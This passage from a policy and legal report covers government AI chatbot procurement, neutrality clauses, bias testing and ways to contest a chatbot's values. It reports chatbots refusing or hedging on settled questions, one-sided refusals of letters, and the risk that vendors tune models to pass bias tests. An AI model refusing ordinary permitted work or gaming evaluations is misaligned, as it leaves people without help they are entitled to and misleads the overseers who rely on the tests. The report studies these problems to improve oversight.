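To learn that, the agency has to use the memo's optional list. Besides the prompts, filters and later modifications described earlier, it can request the results of the vendor's bias tests. These may include paired prompts, in which a tester asks matching political questions, such as one about each party, and compares the answers. The agency can also ask about training done abroad and about changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including those of American states and foreign countries.

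A footnote allows agencies to ask for more documentation for public-facing models but does not require them to. An agency can therefore accept the same four items of documentation for a chatbot that answers millions of people as for a tool that summarizes reports for a dozen employees.

Vought also told agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to a vendor's eligibility and payment. The label supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor must then pay the cost of removing its model. The label could also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a company that knowingly bills it while hiding a material breach. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but doesn't settle whether a term is material. Even so, a vendor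 that promises neutrality while knowing its model fails the agency's tests would take a risk by counting on a court to find the term immaterial.

The memo does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there where practicable. Agencies also do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source license. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, and a clause already in a signed contract would stay in the contract after the memo expires.

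### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department's Acquisition Letter 2026-05, dated May 8, 2026, shows how much an agency can add to its contracts. It contains a clause that contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, must include in covered contracts where AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

Under the clause's own definition of neutrality, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behavior. The user can still explicitly request a particular perspective, so a chatbot could write a letter against the work requirement for someone who asked for one.

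This is stricter than the order in one respect. The order forbids developers to encode judgments intentionally, but the Energy Department can demand a remedy for systematic bias that nobody intended. That seems fair to the public, who get a slanted answer whether or not anyone intended it, but it exposes the vendor to liability for something it may not know how to prevent.

The word "viewpoint" causes another difficulty. If someone asks whether fraud decided the 2020 election, a truthful answer puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage, and the clause doesn't state whether truth-seeking or neutrality takes priority. A sensible contracting officer would apply neutrality to opinions and truth-seeking to facts. But the government decides in the first instance whether the vendor has complied, so the vendor depends on the officer reading the clause that way.

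The clause also turns several of OMB's optional requests into standard terms. The vendor must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and check its compliance at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. It must give the department, on request, information on the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behavior. It must also fix systematic bias at its own expense. If it fails to do so after notice and time to correct the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend features, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or pursue termination.

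The vendor also acknowledges in the clause that the system's outputs are "advisory only". An agency might cite this label to show that a chatbot's answer was not final agency action.

The letter does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. Lawrence Livermore, where staff were testing Grok, is one of those laboratories.

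### GSA's clause from March to October

GSA has more influence over the market because other agencies buy through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA drafted clause 552.239-7001 for AI purchases and rewrote it twice in 2026.

GSA released its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA used the comment process for Schedule updates instead of traditional notice and comment. A week earlier, the President had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presented the draft against the background of that dispute.

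A revised draft appeared in the Federal Register on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) set an August 3 deadline for comments. The agency announced the final version on September 28, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, and the clause took effect on October 19.

The final text is in RGO-2026-01, a document containing *class deviations*, or agency-wide departures from GSA's published purchasing rules. Contracting officers can use a deviation before its effective date and must use it afterward. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) keeps a deviation in effect until GSA withdraws it or puts it into the regulations. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another comment period, so the wording could change again.

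*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the final clause and compares some of them with the June draft.

| Subject | March draft | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | A license for "any lawful Government purpose" | GSA narrowed the license in June |
| Refusals | The model must not refuse a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies | Will's account of the final clause mentions no such rule |
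| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles, with DEI as an example; no intentional ideological judgments | The final clause drops the ban on ideological judgments and requires "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers |
| Vendor's own terms | The clause overrides them where they conflict | The final clause still does |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
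| Cost of removing the model | The vendor pays reasonable costs if it breaches the principles and the agency terminates | The final clause caps the vendor's share at 25% of the affected order |

The March rule on refusals would have given agencies the most control over the message. Suppose the Department of Agriculture bought a chatbot through GSA and told it to defend work requirements for food assistance. The developer's policy against taking sides would not have justified a refusal. But GSA added that the vendor did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. So the developer would have had to remove a refusal caused by a filter, but presumably not one caused by training.

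The same draft would have barred the vendor from intentionally encoding ideological judgments. It also left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can easily discover, so the vendor could no longer have justified a slant by disclosing it. An agency could therefore have demanded arguments for its own policy from a vendor that had promised not to add its own. These duties are compatible, but they show that the "neutrality" requirement would have restricted only the vendor.

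The draft would have let buyers and vendors renegotiate the license and the rule on refusals in individual orders, but not the neutrality duty or the priority of GSA's clause over the vendor's terms.

By June, GSA had retreated on the license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this among the new protections for contractors, along with written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination. But the duties now had to pass down the whole supply chain. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), they would reach developers, operators and integrators that might have no contract with the government.

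In the final clause, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to respond to factual questions and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The clause keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but drops the express promise of neutrality.

GSA can still act on a model's politics. It can run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". A vendor that made every reasonable effort and breached nothing could still have its model suspended because officials disliked the results. Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

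GSA's clause overrides fewer of the vendor's terms than it did in March. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause takes precedence over *conflicting* policies and terms of service, including click-through terms. A vendor's policy against political persuasion plainly conflicted with the March version, which banned refusals under such policies. If the final clause contains no such ban, the policy may not conflict with it, and the agency would need to write the task it wants into its order.

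The final clause may also fall short of the President's order, which requires contracts to include terms obliging the model to comply with both principles. A duty to make reasonable efforts at factual accuracy doesn't obviously satisfy the neutrality principle. An agency that takes that principle seriously will add a clause like the Energy Department's, and the vendor will then have to meet the stricter terms anyway.

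### Objections from companies and civil rights groups

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft by the August deadline, and many companies complained that it was holding the wrong party responsible. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies software platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried instead about developers who publish their models for anyone to download. These developers may never see government data or deal with an agency, so they could not carry out the duties the clause would pass down to them.

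The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, wrote that companies operating someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is right about a reseller, which can add instructions and filters but can't inspect the training. That is a good reason to make the reseller disclose what it knows and test what it sells, but a weaker reason to require nothing, since the agency has even less access to the training.

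GSA accepted part of the argument. The final duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts on the principles, and the final wording is close to that.

Civil rights and digital rights groups worried more about how officials would use the neutrality language. In a joint letter to GSA, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Upturn named the principles as a key concern. The result only partly satisfied them. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, who supports testing for bias but said "I don't know what unsolicited ideological content means exactly". She feared that officials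 could call content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought that even the term "objectivity" left officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than the earlier drafts did.

McSherry's objection to the final text seems the most serious. A court or contract board can check an income limit by looking it up, but it has no similar way to decide whether a paragraph about work requirements contains "ideological content". The word "unsolicited" helps only if everyone agrees on what the user asked for. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most references to the principles. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually, but that the order limited how much GSA could remove.

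Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that under the March draft, the government might treat testing for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such testing. The final clause reduces that risk by no longer naming DEI, though the order still names it.

### How the contract affects who is speaking

A contract's terms are evidence of how much the agency controls the chatbot's message, and control was the factor that decided *Shurtleff*, the Boston flag case. A clause naming the agency as the speaker is not enough to make it one. The more of the message the agency fixes, the stronger its claim to be the speaker and the weaker the vendor's.

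A general promise of neutrality in the contract determines very little of what the chatbot says, and it may even weaken the agency's claim that the answers are its own speech. Suppose the Department of Agriculture's chatbot says, unprompted, that work requirements are a good policy, and the contract prohibits the vendor from building in such opinions. The department would have trouble persuading a judge that the opinion was its own message, because it had paid for a chatbot without built-in opinions.

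The department has a stronger position if its order for the chatbot also states its own view and attaches the policy paper supporting that view. The right to test the model under GSA's clause also helps, but only if the department reads the answers and demands changes. Ownership helps a little too, and under the March draft the government would have owned both its system prompts and the model's outputs.

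The vendor's position weakens for the same reasons, and a neutrality promise weakens it further. If the Energy Department complains that a model favors one party, the vendor could defend the answers as its own protected expression, but doing so would come close to admitting that it breached the clause it signed promising that the model would not favor any party.

The vendor's strongest remaining claim concerns the model it sells to everyone, because the words "design, train" in the final GSA clause cover that model as well as the agency's copy. Few developers would refuse to make reasonable efforts at accuracy. But if an agency used a contract to make a developer retrain its public model on a political question, the dispute over unconstitutional conditions would arise again.

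Federal agencies require this neutrality because a president told them to, and the Free Speech Clause doesn't require it. A later president could revoke the order or prefer models that promote the administration's policies, within the other limits on government speech. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a person who gets a slanted answer from America.gov can't sue for a breach of the order's principles.

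It is less clear whether an agency may slant a chatbot it bought as neutral. The order restricts what *developers* encode, and an official who adds "defend work requirements" to the system prompt is not the developer, so the order, read literally, allows the instruction. But the instruction fits poorly with the exception for judgments that are "readily accessible to the end user", because a member of the public who asks about food assistance hasn't requested the argument and can't see the instruction. Publishing the instruction would mostly remove that objection.

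### Contracts that states sign

The order and the memo cover only federal agencies, so neither applies to the state human services department in the running example, but the department's contract may still contain some of the same terms. GSA's March draft defined "Government" to include any body that may buy through GSA under two federal statutes, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from the Schedule. If the department bought its chatbot that way, it should check whether the contract includes GSA's clause.

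States also have their own purchasing rules, which differ widely. Since 2024, for example, California has required bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer and to complete a factsheet about it. This requirement is more like OMB's request for documents than its neutrality principle.

Federal and state demands can apply to the same model. A developer that adjusts its model to comply with a state law against algorithmic discrimination may have to report the change if a federal agency asks. When governments differ only in the message they want, giving the model separate instructions for each will often be enough. One state could buy a chatbot that defends the work requirement and a neighboring state could buy one that takes no side, both built on the same model.

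## Writing the value specification and testing it

An agency has to write its chatbot's value specification without knowing how a court would classify the answers, so the specification should work under every classification. If an answer counts as government speech, the agency will want to show that an official with authority chose the message. If it counts as agency action, any legal interpretation it contains should come from something the agency has already published. Because the vendor may have speech rights in the output, the specification should describe only the service the agency is buying, not what the company must believe or build into its other products.

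The human services department could do all this in a few dated pages. The director of the food assistance program would sign them, and the department would post them online with the system prompt attached.

### Four kinds of question

The specification needs a different rule for each kind of question. A single instruction to "be neutral" would be a mistake, because a resident who asks for the income limit doesn't want several perspectives on it.

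| Kind of question | Rule | Sample line of system prompt | Legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law and agency policy: "What is the income limit?" | Repeat the published rule and link to it | "Take income limits only from the attached table. Add that anyone may apply and that a caseworker decides." | The answer adds nothing to what officials have already decided |
| Facts: "Did the work requirement raise employment?" | Give the best-supported answer and its uncertainty | "If the attached studies point one way, say so, even if the result is awkward for the department." | The Free Speech Clause doesn't require the government to balance facts, and people rely on official ones |
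| Contested policy: "Is the work requirement a good policy?" | Follow the approach that a named official has approved | "If asked whether a benefits policy is good, say that this service does not judge policies. Link to the department's statement of its reasons." | The department may take a side or stay silent in its own speech |
| Help with the user's own speech: "Write to my legislator opposing it" | Give the same help whatever the opinion | "If you would write a letter for a policy, write one against it on request, with equal care." | The resident is the speaker, so helping only one side risks viewpoint discrimination |

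Models can present several viewpoints on questions that call for a direct answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a model should answer these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. That model is old, and someone could reasonably disagree about which rights are beyond debate. But a benefits chatbot that behaved the same way would present a clear rule as debatable.

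Some questions are hard to sort. "Does caring for my sick mother count as work?" belongs with settled law only if the department has published its reading of the statute. Until then, the chatbot should say that a caseworker will decide and explain how to apply. "Does the work requirement actually work, and should we keep it?" combines a question of fact with one of policy. The prompt can instruct the model to answer the factual part first and then follow the rule for contested policy.

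The rule on facts is only as fair as the choice of "attached studies", so the specification should name the person who selects them and state how often that person reviews them.

### Three policies for contested questions

For contested questions, the department can have the chatbot state the department's position, present the main views or decline to answer. None of these is fully neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that a moderate position is still a political position, and that taking no position tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people's biases affect the training data, and because a model's replies vary randomly, so it could be balanced on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

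"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should aim for an approximation, since neutrality comes in degrees, and compares eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering, presenting all reasonable views, and labeling a slant. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users and topics alike, mirroring each user's politics, and disclosing the system's biases. The last relies on the market to offer people a choice of differently slanted models. The market approach suits a benefits office badly because people have only one such office to ask. Mirroring suits it badly too, because if the chatbot told supporters and opponents of a policy what each wanted to hear, the department would have no message of its own.

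The department has its best claim to be the speaker if the chatbot states the department's position in text that an official approved. This approach is also candid, and residents can learn why the rule exists. But people who came for help with groceries may resent the argument, the developer may refuse to supply it, and the department must remember to turn it off when an election campaign makes it unlawful.

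Users seem to prefer answers that present the main views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that when Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors prompted models to take a neutral stance, people rated the results as less biased and of higher quality. Deciding which views to include is difficult. In a Washington Post test, only Google's Gemini offered an argument for conquering foreign territory for its resources (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* points out that on some subjects the "other side" contradicts scientific consensus or basic rights. Officials can reduce the problem by approving a short list of arguments for each foreseeable question, which also strengthens the department's claim that the answer is its own.

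Declining to answer takes little work, is easy to apply equally and, as a limit on subject matter, is easy to defend in court. The main risk is that the model declines too often. When America.gov refused to say who won the 2020 election, it treated a settled fact as political commentary. Refusals also frustrate people, and they become a form of bias if they fall mostly on one side.

Declining is probably enough for most benefits offices, as long as the chatbot still answers the factual part of the question and links to the department's published reasons. An agency whose job includes explaining policy choices, such as a legislature's budget office, has a better reason to present the main views.

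### How far a chatbot moves opinions

Chatbots can change people's minds without being told to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. On US political issues, which included benefit reform, participants who discussed the proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and 44% said the conversation had changed their views. This average includes movement in either direction, and some of it may come from people answering slightly differently the second time.

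This influence isn't necessarily bad. The average shifts tended to go the same way as those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material and debated it. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models, so changing vendors may alter the influence less than an agency expects.

A slant in the instructions is more worrying. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 299 people used either a neutral GPT-3.5 chatbot or one with hidden liberal or conservative instructions. Participants divided a city's money between four services. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and people who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. A smaller experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Online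 Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had a similar result. Among its 83 participants, 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who used a balanced one.

Instructing a chatbot to be persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Prompts increased the models' persuasiveness by as much as 27%, and further training increased it by as much as 51%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. If the department writes "make the strongest possible case for the work requirement", it should expect more false statements under its own name.

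Disclosure helps if it is specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a simple label before the chat, while others saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and quoted its instructions. The label had a small effect, but the card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least two points on each. The researchers had picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so the benefit might be smaller on other issues. Still, this is a good reason to show the relevant instruction in the chat window as well as on a page that few residents will visit.

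General warnings have a more mixed record. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation makes people harder to persuade. Its wording probably explains some of the difference between its effect and that of the simple label. But a warning can also make people resist good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with a version of ChatGPT that tried, truthfully, to correct beliefs that most academic economists reject. The chatbot persuaded people less when they had first read that it was politically biased. A benefits department should therefore attach its disclosure only to answers that argue for a policy. If it put "this chatbot may be biased" above every answer, some residents might not believe the correct income limit.

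### Measuring even-handedness

The two best-known company tests date from late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A second model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

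Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Charged questions produced the most bias, and among these, liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. In a sample of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask about politics, so it is weak evidence of how often answers to political questions are biased. The test also leaves out web search, so it is a poor guide to a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents.

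Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 paired prompts, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy, on 150 topics. A grader model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refuses. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Refusal rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

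The grader in that test was itself a Claude model. It agreed with GPT-5 on individual pairs 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But graders can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. An agency should have people read a sample of the graded pairs, particularly those where one reply is polite but doesn't do what was asked.

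Both companies have kept testing. In 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions its evaluation but gives no new scores.

A stricter test gives much lower numbers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses matched prompts, on pairs such as socialism and capitalism, but scores the consistency of tone and framing separately from whether the replies are substantively helpful. A grader checks tone and framing against a list of 38 rhetorical techniques. The scores are separate because a model can look balanced by hedging on everything, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the user's question invites. Asked to criticize a religion, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered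 a more careful critique.

Other researchers test for political slant by asking readers to rate answers. In Hall's study, as Harrison describes it, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived the slant. This is useful evidence for an agency that wants both parties' trust, but Hall acknowledges that a correct answer may look slanted and a neutral-looking one may be wrong.

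The Washington Post reused that study's questions and had a reporter classify the answers. Schaul limited each answer to 30 words. OpenAI and Google objected that they could not reproduce the results, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. Anthropic's objection is a fair criticism of the test as a guide to ordinary use. It also matters for the department, because an instruction such as "answer in two sentences" may leave no room for one side of an argument.

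| Test | What counts as balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Equal helpfulness to both sides | 66% to 97% |
| Phan and colleagues, framing | Matching tone and rhetoric | 25% to 47% for leading models |
| Phan and colleagues, helpfulness | Substantive help to each side | 64% to 88% for leading models |
| Schaul | Both left and right arguments within 30 words | One-sided left answers from 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 80% (GPT-5.5) |

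A contract's demand for "95% neutrality" means almost nothing unless the contract specifies the test. Published scores measure a model as its developer configured it, and Anthropic notes that customers who build on Claude can give it their own values. So the department has to test its own chatbot with its documents, prompt, filters and length limit in place.

The department's document store deserves particular attention, because a neutral system prompt may not be enough if the store explains the case for the work requirement in detail and barely mentions the case against it. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about political parties from information that the researchers supplied. With good information, scores for the German parties were between 94% and 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the information was missing, vague or contradictory. The largest gap came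 when the information was missing, and one model scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others.

### A worked test

Suppose the department lets its chatbot write letters to legislators and wants to know whether it helps both sides equally. Staff write 150 pairs of requests that match as closely as possible, except that one resident supports the work requirement and the other opposes it. They send each of the 300 requests in a separate conversation, so that no answer affects another, and record which ones the chatbot refuses.

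The chatbot refuses 6 letters supporting the requirement (4%) and 18 opposing it (12%), a gap of 8 percentage points. In 3 pairs it refuses both letters.

| | Opposing letter refused | Opposing letter written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting letter refused | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Supporting letter written | 15 | 129 | 144 |
| Total | 18 | 132 | 150 |

The chatbot refused both letters in 3 pairs and wrote both in 129, so only the other 18 pairs give any sign of favoritism. In 15 of those it refused only the letter opposing the requirement, and in 3 only the letter supporting it. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven. If the chatbot favored neither side, each one-sided refusal would be like a coin toss. Of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, 988 have three heads or fewer, a probability of about 0.0038. Doubling that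 to include equally uneven splits the other way gives a p-value of about 0.008.

An unbiased chatbot would produce a split this uneven less than once in a hundred tests. This is good evidence of a real difference, though its size is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 13 points. A smaller test could easily have missed it. With 30 pairs, the same chatbot might have produced a split of 3 to 1, which has a p-value of about 0.6, and the department might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was unbiased.

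The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If 12 of the 15 refusals came from rewordings of one request, the department has found a problem with how the model handles that request, and the p-value greatly overstates the evidence for a general slant. Staff should also repeat the test, because the model may not refuse the same requests each time.

The chatbot may have refused because of the developer's training, a filter or a careless word in the department's own prompt, and a refusal count doesn't show which. Rerunning the pairs with the filter off, and then without the department's instructions, would narrow down the cause. Once the department has these results, it can no longer claim that it didn't know about the refusals, whatever caused them.

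The count also doesn't measure the quality of the letters that the chatbot did write. Staff need to score those separately, without knowing which side each grader supports or which result the department hopes for. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries, shows why the two scores should be kept separate. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Both models' bias scores fell substantially when pairs with refusals or rejected premises were excluded, so much of the difference had come from whether the models engaged at all.

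Equal treatment is the right goal for letters of opinion, but not when one side's requests contain more false claims. Suppose several requests opposing the requirement asked the chatbot to state that it had cut off a million families when the real number was 40,000. The chatbot would be right to refuse those, and the 15 to 3 split might show only that staff wrote more false claims into one side's requests. Each pair should therefore contain two accurate requests or two inaccurate ones.

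For questions of fact, the department should measure accuracy rather than balance. If the best studies find that the requirement didn't raise employment, a chatbot that gives equal support to "it did" and "it didn't" gets a perfect score for balance but misinforms half the people who ask.

### Common failures

A chatbot can pass this test in March and fail it in April because the vendor has updated the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. Most people would welcome that change, but a department that had approved answers stating only its own position would find that they now included objections. Answers can also change under the same model name. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that researchers put some 12,000 election questions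 to about a dozen models almost daily in 2024 and found that the traits the models associated with candidates shifted over time.

The department should ask for a fixed model version, advance notice of changes and time to rerun its test pairs before an update goes live. The GSA clause's seven-day notice of changes that materially increase bias helps, but it relies on the vendor to detect the increase.

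A hidden vendor instruction is harder to find. The department may write "help with letters on either side" while the reseller's prompt, which nobody at the department has seen, contains an instruction to avoid political persuasion. The model's refusals could then look random. The Decoder suspected something similar when Grok's answers leaned left on many of the Post's questions but were exclusively right-leaning on transgender rights, matching Elon Musk's position. One topic is weak evidence of deliberate intervention, since training could produce the same answers. The department can ask for the vendor's prompts, as M-26-04 encourages federal agencies to do. If the vendor won't share them, the department can send the same pairs directly to the developer's model and compare its refusals with those from the reseller's version.

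The test can also be slanted. If supporters of the work requirement write all 150 pairs, they may give their own side calm, well-informed requests and make the opponents sound furious. The chatbot might then refuse the opponents' requests because they are angry, and the department would mistake this for political bias or try to fix it by loosening the wrong rule. Advocacy groups on each side should write their own requests and check the other side's for matching tone, length and accuracy. Staff can add phrasing from real conversations, with personal details removed, because residents don't write like advocates. The department should withhold some of the pairs from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the chatbot to pass them.

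## Choosing a route to contest the values

Suppose a resident asks the benefits chatbot whether the work requirement is a good policy, and it replies with three paragraphs of praise. She has lost no benefits and remains free to disagree. Her only objection is that a public office should not use its help page this way. She can complain in several places, but rarely in court.

### When a listener can sue

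To sue in federal court, a person needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and a court order could repair. In *Valley Forge Christian College v. Americans United* (1982), the federal government gave a religious college a 77-acre former military hospital site. Members of a group that defends the separation of church and state learned of it from a press release and sued. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that they lacked standing because seeing the government do something they disagreed with was not an injury.

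The resident at least received the offending answer herself. That would help her sue if the answer had promoted religion, because lower courts have often let people sue over religious displays they regularly encounter, but they have no similar practice for political messages.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes the resident's position harder. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The users could not show that particular officials had caused the removal of their posts and would probably do so again. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to read what other people would have posted. The Court called that theory "startlingly broad" and said a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker whom the government has silenced. The resident wants the department to say something different, and nobody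 has silenced a speaker she wanted to hear.

If a filter blocks her own message, however, she has an injury, and as long as the filter stays on, she can easily show that it will happen again.

A one-sided refusal may also be enough of an injury to sue over. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a retired man challenged a Social Security rule that favored women, even though the statute ensured that winning would bring him no money. The Court held that unequal treatment was itself an injury, though he lost on the merits. If a chatbot refuses to write a resident's letter but writes letters for the other side, the resident could make the same argument, even if the department would respond by ending letters for everyone.

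Unequal service can also support standing, but only for the people who receive it. Under *Allen v. Wright* (1984), a resident with a Hispanic name could sue if the chatbot gave her worse answers because of her name, but someone who only read about those answers could not. An advocacy group can't create an injury by paying to test the chatbot either, because *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) bars organizations from establishing standing through their own spending.

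State courts set their own rules. California lets taxpayers sue to stop unlawful public spending, which is how the parks bond case, *Stanson*, began. But a taxpayer still has to show that the spending is unlawful, and a slanted answer about the work requirement usually doesn't make it unlawful.

### Complaining to the agency and the vendor

The easiest route is the feedback form, which anyone can use. The resident should save a dated copy of the answer and say what she thinks is wrong with it. If the problem comes from one document or one line of the prompt, someone could fix it the same day, but nobody has to reply.

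Her complaint may also not reach the agency. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) points out that the feedback channels the White House memo requires mostly reach only the vendor, which then decides whether to change anything. She can send the agency a copy, which takes little effort and makes it harder for officials to say later that they didn't know.

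Organizations have tried this on a larger scale. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, Common Cause and other groups asked the White House budget office in August 2025 to block Grok from federal work, arguing that Grok violated the "woke AI" order. In a later letter, a coalition asked GSA to publish its assessment of the model. A GSA official had told FedScoop that Grok 4 met the agency's guidelines after testing. In March 2026, Hickok found that federal agencies were still using Grok widely.

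### Requesting the prompt, filters and test results

In July 2026, Public Citizen moved from letters to records requests. Anyone can request records under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) without giving a reason, and the agency has 20 working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. Standing is not an obstacle, because in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) the Supreme Court treated the denial of records that a person had requested under a disclosure law as an injury in itself. So the resident who can't sue a federal agency over its chatbot's answer could sue over its refusal to release the chatbot's instructions.

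There seems to be no public ruling yet on a request for an agency chatbot's system prompt. Public records requests about AI have so far mostly concerned employees' own conversations with AI tools. No court had published a decision on those requests either when the media lawyer Steve Zansberg surveyed the law in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

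An agency would probably start with Exemption 5, which protects internal discussion before a decision. Harper's *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* describes how the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withheld more than 100 documents about using AI to choose regulations to cut, arguing that the exemption covered AI prompts. In *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used*, the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward explains that it has sued HUD and the State Department over AI records. Whatever the outcome, the argument fits a public chatbot badly, because a prompt in use is an instruction officials have already adopted, and *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) denies this protection to an agency's "working law". Earlier drafts of the prompt would be much easier to withhold.

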